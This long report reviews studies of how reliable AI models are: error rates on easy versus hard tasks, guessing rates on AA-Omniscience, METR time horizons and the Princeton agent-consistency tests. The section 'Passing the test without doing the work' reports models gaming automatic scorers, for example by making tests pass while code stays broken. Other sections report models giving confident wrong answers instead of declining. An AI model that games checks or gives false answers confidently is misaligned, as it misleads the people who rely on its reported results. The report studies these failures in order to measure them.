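But the models still made errors on instances that looked easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest instances, after a correction for lucky guesses on the science questions. The GPT models did better but still failed on simple anagrams, city questions and editing tasks. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

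A model's errors can correlate strongly with difficulty even if the model has no safe range. Suppose two models each solve 70% of anagrams. One solves every anagram up to a certain length and none beyond it, while the other's success rate falls from 95% on the shortest to 45% on the longest. Both models fail more often on longer anagrams, but only the first has a range that a user can delegate without checking. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to that sharp cutoff, and called this difficulty concordance. Tuned models scored worse on it than raw ones, although they gave more correct answers.

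GPT-4 also improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on instances of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Average accuracy can therefore rise without giving users a new range of tasks where the model is reliable, and the rise may encourage them to assume there is one. The researchers describe people who see a model add 50-digit numbers, start using it as a calculator, and then get a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92". Rewriting the request as "3913 + 92 =" may fix the error (a later section covers sensitivity to wording in current agents).

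The test was better suited to finding unsafe difficulty ranges than to confirming safe ones. The researchers sorted each family into 30 groups by difficulty, which left about 52 anagrams in each group. A model that errs on 5% of such anagrams would still have about a 7% chance of getting all 52 right. The 15 phrasings add less evidence than they seem to, because they repeat the same anagrams. So a perfect score on one group would be weak grounds for delegating work where one error in a thousand matters.

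### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model that can't answer hard questions can still be safe on them if it declines to answer. The early GPT models left many questions unanswered. Later ones rarely did, and GPT-4 almost never did, but wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers.

Larger models also tend to be tuned, so Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing raw and tuned versions of LLaMA and BLOOM. Each pair had learnt from the same text. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Larger models gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, and among raw models wrong answers became considerably more common with size.

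Much of what the study counted as avoidance in the early models was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, and explicit admissions of ignorance were more typical of the tuned models. The avoidance therefore doesn't show that the early models were more cautious. Still, a user can spot a garbled reply more easily than a plausible but wrong city, which looks just like a correct answer.

The study also found only weak links between the difficulty of a question and how often models declined to answer, and only in a few models and task families. A stronger link would at least protect users where errors are most likely, but the share of avoidant answers rarely rose faster than the share of wrong ones. The researchers looked for prompt phrasings that might make answers reliable within some range of difficulty, but some phrasings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy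 ones.

### What human checkers accepted

The second human study tested whether people would catch the errors. Participants saw questions with the models' answers and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous outcome was a wrong answer that a participant marked as correct.

This outcome was rare enough to create a safe operating region only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are easy to check. Anyone can compare the letters of "quoting" with those of "ngiotuq", even after failing to solve the anagram. But to check an answer about which city near Toronto has the most people, a participant has to know the right answer or look it up, just as they would to answer the question themselves. This fits the customs comparison, where the boundary depended on the reviewer as much as on the model.

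Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often. This matters for any office that plans to check answers to difficult questions carefully, because a person can't tell that an answer is wrong just by recognizing that the question is hard.

Zhou and colleagues name several limits. Most participants were not experts, so the findings apply better to ordinary users than to experts, such as a chemist checking chemistry answers. Nobody knew how often people use each of the 15 phrasings in practice. The study also left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, which now handle much of the work that people delegate. A current assistant can pass a long addition to a calculator, so the addition results in particular are weak evidence about today's products.

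### Easy errors in newer models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues followed the study with a collection of examples from four newer models, two of which reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but then answered "mummy" for "myyum", which spells "yummy". Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B also solved a hard anagram and missed the same easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a difficult city question correctly but got a simpler one wrong. On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

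These examples show that reasoning models can fail on easy instances after solving hard ones, but not how often, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the problem and did not report how many other attempts succeeded.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness Mowshowitz had thought was in the past. This too is one person's impression, but it concerns a kind of failure that an anagram test would miss.

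Systematic evidence on easy-task errors in current models is scarce. Two results are relevant but indirect, because neither measures errors against a human scale of difficulty. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a comparison of leading models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than the version before it. But it lost 14 points on one test in the firm's coding index because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. The contract study in the first section found errors in about three in ten of the dates that models extracted, and most people would call dates the easy part of a contract.

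Errors on easy tasks have probably become rarer, because models now get so much more right. To find out how rare they are on a given kind of work, an office has to test easy instances of that work, since success on hard instances is poor evidence of success on easy ones.

### How often current models guess

The evidence on abstention is much more current. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share of non-correct answers that were wrong rather than avoidant. Artificial Analysis now publishes almost the same ratio for new models, based on a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

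Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test appeared, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from before and after these changes are therefore not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis calls its ratio the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

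The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model could not answer on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two hypothetical models each face 100 questions. The first gets 90 right and 6 wrong and declines 4, so its guessing rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The second gets 40 right and 6 wrong and declines 54, so its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Of the answers they gave, about 6% of the first model's and 13% of the second's are wrong, so the second model's answers are less reliable in this example even though it has the lower guessing rate.

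The same calculation works with the published figures for real models. Any two of accuracy, the guessing rate and the firm's net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) determine the third.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
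| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below only Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so it gave wrong answers to somewhere between 12% and 21% of all questions.

The best model for a user depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with an unanswered question. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon break even when a wrong answer costs about four times as much. For example, if looking up an unanswered question costs $10, Fable 5.2 is cheaper if a wrong answer costs less than about $40, and Carbon is cheaper above that. This assumes that the questions are like those in the test, that nobody checks the answers, and that partial answers count as unanswered.

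The guessing rate has two weaknesses as a measure of caution. First, it can get worse when a model improves. If the invented model with 90 right answers learnt the answers to the 4 questions it declined, it would have 94 right, 6 wrong and none declined, and its guessing rate would rise from 60% to 100%. Second, the rate counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model had good reason to give it. Suppose a model knows 51 answers for certain, is 70% sure of each of another 40, and has no idea about the last 9. If its confidence is well calibrated and it declines only the last 9, it will get 79 right and 12 wrong. Fable 5.2 has the same totals, but they don't show whether it also answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

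The rate also changes with settings and versions. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% at high reasoning effort but on 4% at medium. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On the revised questions, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and rose to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This increase is another reason to retest after an update.

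AA-Omniscience leaves one of the 2024 findings untested because it does not grade questions by how hard people expect them to be. It therefore cannot show whether today's more cautious models decline mainly hard questions or also ones users would consider trivial.

### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this guessing on tests that don't penalize errors. Penalties would reverse the incentive. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its average score from 60 to 64 if there is no penalty, but lowers it to 28 if each wrong answer loses a point. The researchers argue that scoring should change on the main tests, because adding another hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the others.

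The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. By Chow's rule, that 50% threshold suits a user for whom an error is twice as bad as a refusal. It is far too low for the pharmacist, for whom a wrong dose may be a hundred times as bad as a refusal, and who would want a threshold of 99%.

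Guessing now also has a small effect on the firm's overall ranking of models. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and avoiding false answers makes up 5%. OpenAI's guessing rate fell after the test appeared, and developers may have been responding to the penalty. The timing is not good evidence that they were, since they may have had other reasons, such as complaints from customers.

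The spread between companies suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same public tests, yet their models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%. A developer can evidently train a highly ranked model that often declines to answer. Zhou and colleagues point to developers' tuning as another cause, because it has usually penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain. If the people who rate or buy models prefer confident answers, changing the tests will not remove that preference.

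A penalty also helps only if a model can distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest. A model that does this poorly can reduce its errors only by declining many questions it would have got right. The four frontier models in the previous section scored poorly at strict thresholds.

Moros-Daval, one of the 2024 study's researchers, is working on abstention that takes difficulty into account. The method in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025) withholds answers when the model's estimated confidence falls below a threshold, as in Chow's rule. Researchers usually judge such rules by overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the remaining errors fall on questions that users consider trivial. Moros-Daval instead plots correct, wrong and withheld answers against human difficulty at each threshold, and looks for a threshold at which the model either answers easy questions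 correctly or withholds its answer. The published example is a LLaMA model doing simple addition, so it is not yet known whether the approach can create a safe region on tasks that people find hard to check.

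## Tests that relate success to the length of a task

Zhou and colleagues needed a separate measure of difficulty for most kinds of task, such as the number of letters in an anagram or carries in a sum. The time a skilled person needs can measure difficulty for almost any kind of work, and an office can usually estimate it before delegating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses this time to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the person, so its time horizon doesn't show how long it can work unattended.

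### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, took people a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia took a minute, writing a script to convert data into another format took 56 minutes, and the longest tasks took around 30 hours.

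METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with broadly the same instructions and tools as the models, and records how long each successful attempt takes. The length of a task is the geometric mean of those times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours rather than two and a half. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's.

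The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR currently runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task must be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the purchasing office's 200 contracts are 200 short tasks, not one long one.

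Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's passes and fails. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

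A technical note on these calculations by METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### From even odds to one failure in a hundred

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. This fivefold gap is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same gap in their data. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/5, which makes β about 0.86. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the formula multiplies 40 hours by 0.0048, giving a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes.

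So a model that can do half of all week-long tasks may still fail one time in a hundred on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. The pharmacist needed that 99% success rate for doses. With this slope, tasks must be about 15 times shorter to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten.

Splitting a long job into short pieces helps when someone checks each piece before the next one builds on it. Without those checks, splitting can make success less likely. Suppose an eight-hour job has an 80% chance of success when undivided, and someone divides it into forty 12-minute pieces that each have a 99% chance. If the pieces fail independently and any failure spoils the job, the whole job succeeds only 67% of the time.

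When checking is quick and dependable, however, even a 50% success rate can be useful. If a reviewer needs two hours to establish whether a 40-hour programming job works, and a person redoes it when it doesn't, delegation takes an average of 22 hours of human time instead of 40. METR's headline figure is therefore useful to programmers, who can often test a result quickly. But in a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated. METR points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because errors matter a great deal and are hard to find. For the invented model, the 98% horizon is 26 minutes.

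### Why a 99% horizon is so hard to measure

The 12-minute figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR has tried several alternatives, including a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, and a Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on very short tasks. All three curves below pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons.

| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Weibull curve | Cauchy curve |
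|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3.1 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 79 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | Less than a billionth of a second |

On the Cauchy curve, no real task is short enough for 99% success. METR found that the Weibull curve predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve, and it does not list the Cauchy curve among those that did well. But the choice between the Weibull and logistic curves can still halve the 99% horizon.

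Small changes in the data also affect the estimated horizons. METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in its tests in March 2026, so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which also raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. If we apply METR's formula to both sets of results, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds for the real data and about four minutes for the altered data, neither of which is a sensible limit for delegation.

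Flawed tasks are another problem. If 2% of the tasks contain a mistake that makes a pass impossible, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon is zero. In its note on limits, METR therefore calls for far fewer than one faulty task in a hundred, and for about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so a much smaller test could easily miss the failures. METR's whole set has fewer than 300 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to more than a day.

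METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That seems reasonable, but a growth rate doesn't establish how long those high-success horizons are now. For high-stakes work, a published horizon is therefore more useful for ruling tasks out than for approving them. A task close to a model's 80% horizon is too long to expect 99% success. Even for tasks far below that horizon, an office still has to test the model on short tasks of its own.

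### Time horizons up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31. The new tasks changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of one older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates were still within the old margins of error. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

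A month later, the best model was almost too capable for the new set to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because few tasks were long enough to show where the model starts to fail. When METR left out the tasks whose texts and solutions are public, the estimate fell to just over seven hours. Most of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

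METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine public models' ability to speed up AI research, which they describe in the full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

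*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, so "a working week" probably means that the models have about a 50% chance of completing such a task, and the margin of error is probably wide. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

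At this pace a reliability map soon goes out of date. If the invented model's curve shifted at 3.6 months per doubling and kept its slope, eight-hour tasks would go from 80% to 99% success in about 19 months. (A later section compares METR's figures with success by task length inside AI companies.)

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested models on work that cannot be scored automatically. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

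Training may explain part of the gap. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take months to become clear. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the agent reliability study in the first section, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the shortfall, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

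The evidence covers only two kinds of task, both far from ordinary office work, so it supports only limited conclusions about judgement in general. But the model errs more often on the tasks that are also harder to check, which makes delegation difficult. A long time horizon in software is therefore little reason to delegate a choice of strategy, even one that a manager could make in an hour.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

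METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a single flexible curve shared by all the models.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 25 minutes were therefore barely harder for models, on average, than tasks that take 5 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's scale. The new estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 measures, mostly because they were better for models with horizons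 between 2 and 15 minutes.

This affects users of even the best models, because high stakes lower the limit for delegation into that range. The 99% horizon of 12 minutes in the example falls in the middle of it. Replacing a 30-minute task with a 12-minute one might hardly reduce failures, and another feature of the task, such as unclear instructions, might predict them better.

METR had already accepted part of this criticism. In its January note on limits, it wrote that a flexible curve would be better, but that it had too few tasks to fit one properly and preferred a method that is easy to understand. When METR later fitted such a curve to each model separately, it saw no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage of data by sharing one curve among all the models. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and their own measure of overall ability, once rescaled, is almost identical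 to METR's published horizons. Their criticism is mainly about what a given horizon means. They also warn that nobody knows whether the straight line continues for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with an alternative that assumes success decays exponentially with human time. The two approaches ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one set of problems, because the horizons depend on the problems chosen and on the people who supply the human times.

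### Whose hours count

Human completion times are uncertain even on METR's own tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because unusually high figures are often partly due to measurement error. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

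Failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR leaves them out when it calculates human times, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

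An office that uses METR's horizons also has to convert its employees' hours to METR's scale, because METR timed contractors who were new to each task. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that rough conversion, a job that takes an experienced employee one hour could count as 5 to 18 hours. The invented model would succeed on 67–86% of such jobs. Without the conversion, the formula would overestimate its success rate at 96%.

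Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models of the time processed images poorly. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

In some areas, length barely predicts success. METR found only a weak link for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. According to METR, the reason is still unclear. Before using length to set limits, an office should check that the model fails more often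 on the office's longer tasks.

### Passing the test without doing the work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have answers that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or conditions that change during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR cites this result in reply to critics who call its tasks artificial. The reply is a good defense of the trend, but someone delegating messy work should still expect a lower success rate than the published curve implies.

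An automatic score can also be too high, because a model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by making a test pass when the code is still broken. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for such cases, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. In January it also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to exploit this way.

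These decisions can change a horizon substantially. Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, but a quarter of those passes exploit the scoring. Its real success rate is then 60%, and eight hours is no longer its 80% horizon. Passes that don't exploit the scoring may still not be good enough to use. In follow-up work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. An office that checks delegated code only by running tests can miss both problems. For the same reason, a horizon doesn't convert directly into time saved. A later section covers METR's trial with software developers, which studied time saved.

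### What even odds mean for a single task

A model with a 50% success rate can fail at random or fail on the same tasks every time, like the two models in the first section. METR's results for GPT-5 show a mixture of both. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all the tasks and models. When a model attempted one task repeatedly, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If task length alone had determined each run's chance of success, this would have happened in only about 60%. Many of these failures therefore depend on the particular task, and an office can learn more from a few trial runs of a weekly job than from the published horizon.

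## Tests that repeat and reword the same task

A test that runs each task once can give a good estimate of a model's average accuracy, but it can't show which tasks the model always passes, always fails, or passes only sometimes. Someone delegating a particular task also needs to know whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow, and whether it will still work when a colleague words it differently.

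### Eight successes in a row

Two measures describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A programmer who can test eight versions of a function and keep one that works needs a high pass@8, but an airline whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly for all eight customers needs a high pass^8.

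For a set of tasks, each measure is the average across tasks, so it depends on how success rates vary between them. The three invented agents below all have 90% accuracy.

| Success rates across tasks | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 80% on the other half | Over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

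Raising the average accuracy to the eighth power gives 43% for all three agents. This equals pass^8 only if every task has the same success rate. If the rates vary, pass^8 is higher.

A map's usefulness also depends on the spread, as it did for the two models in the first section. If an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks, a user who can recognise those tasks can delegate them without review and have the reviewer check only the rest.

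It takes many repeated runs to show how much success rates vary between tasks. A task with an 80% success rate passes five runs in a row 33% of the time. If the agent with the half-and-half pattern attempts 100 tasks five times each, about 66 tasks will have a perfect record, including about 16 from the riskier half. The next run will succeed 95% of the time on tasks with a perfect record and 80% of the time on the others. Five runs are therefore enough to sort the tasks roughly, but too few to show that any one of them is reliable enough for high-stakes work.

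### The Princeton experiments

In the agent reliability study from the first section, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated their tasks in this way. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. In each task, the agent searches the web, reads files or runs code to find a short factual answer. People usually get more than 90% of these tasks right.

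The other tasks came from τ-bench, in which the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found faulty answer keys or unclear instructions in the other 24.

The protocol called for five runs of each task with identical instructions, at temperature zero for models that allow users to set it. The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, for example through a timeout or a server error. They also changed the format of the tools and their data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00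 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. (The next section covers other ways to forecast success.)

### How the scores work

The study scores each of its four dimensions from 0 to 1. Consistency combines the outcome, the agent's actions, and the time and money it uses. For the outcome, the score is the average over all tasks of:

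outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed on one task. Four successes in five runs give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. A high consistency score is therefore useful only if accuracy is also high or the user can tell which tasks always fail.

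According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results. The consistency figures from that version are therefore too low and are not comparable with the current ones.

Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests scores 0.85.

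The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a failure is 0.81 if the agent was 90% confident and 0.09 if it was 30% confident. The study also reports calibration and discrimination separately, which matters because the predictability score can improve through accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 100% confidence scores 0.5 if it is right half the time and 0.8 if it is right 80% of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

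Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

### Reliability gains beside accuracy gains

Google's models, for example, have improved much less in reliability than in accuracy. According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 11 months later, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The share of failed runs halved, but the gap to a perfect reliability score shrank by less than a fifth.

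The gains were larger on τ-bench. Accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Failures fell by 48%, and the gap between reliability and a perfect score of 1 fell by about 42%, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy on this benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on the airline tasks because they allow fewer kinds of action than the open web. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

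The overall reliability score also understates the progress a user would see. Averaged over both tests, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most models already score close to 1 for handling faults, so that part of the score has little room to rise.

The published τ-bench scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol. If so, GPT-5.2 passed all three runs on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19, which raised pass^3 from just under half to about 70%. The number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, from six to five, so most of the improvement came from tasks that the newer model passed every time. These figures are rough because there are only 26 tasks, but an airline would consider the gain substantial.

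On GAIA, accuracy and outcome consistency together show how often two runs of the same task both succeed. GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.60, so both runs succeed about half of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 79.2% and 0.84, so both runs succeed almost three quarters of the time. The rate at which both runs succeed is about 13 percentage points below single-run accuracy for GPT-5.5 and about 5 points below it for Gemini, a difference that matters to anyone who repeats the same job every week.

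Agents also varied in how they reached the answer across repeated runs. They mostly chose the same types of action each time but in a different order. This makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right, because a reviewer can't compare two runs step by step. On GAIA, the time and money an agent spent on the same task also varied widely, and for most models they varied more on harder tasks.

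### Rewording and broken tools

Rewording a request usually lowered accuracy more than tool faults did. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.99 under tool faults. Under rewording, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 with a median of 0.82, so the typical agent lost almost a fifth of its successes. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, which implies that its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

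Newer models did somewhat better, particularly on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues think the number of possible approaches explains the difference between the two tests. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions. An agent on the open web may start a different search, and each later step builds on the misunderstanding.

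The comparison between faults and rewording is less clear-cut than it looks from the scores, because the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. With a 20% fault rate, a lasting fault would then reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. The format changes also left out some common disruptions, such as replacing one version of a tool with another.

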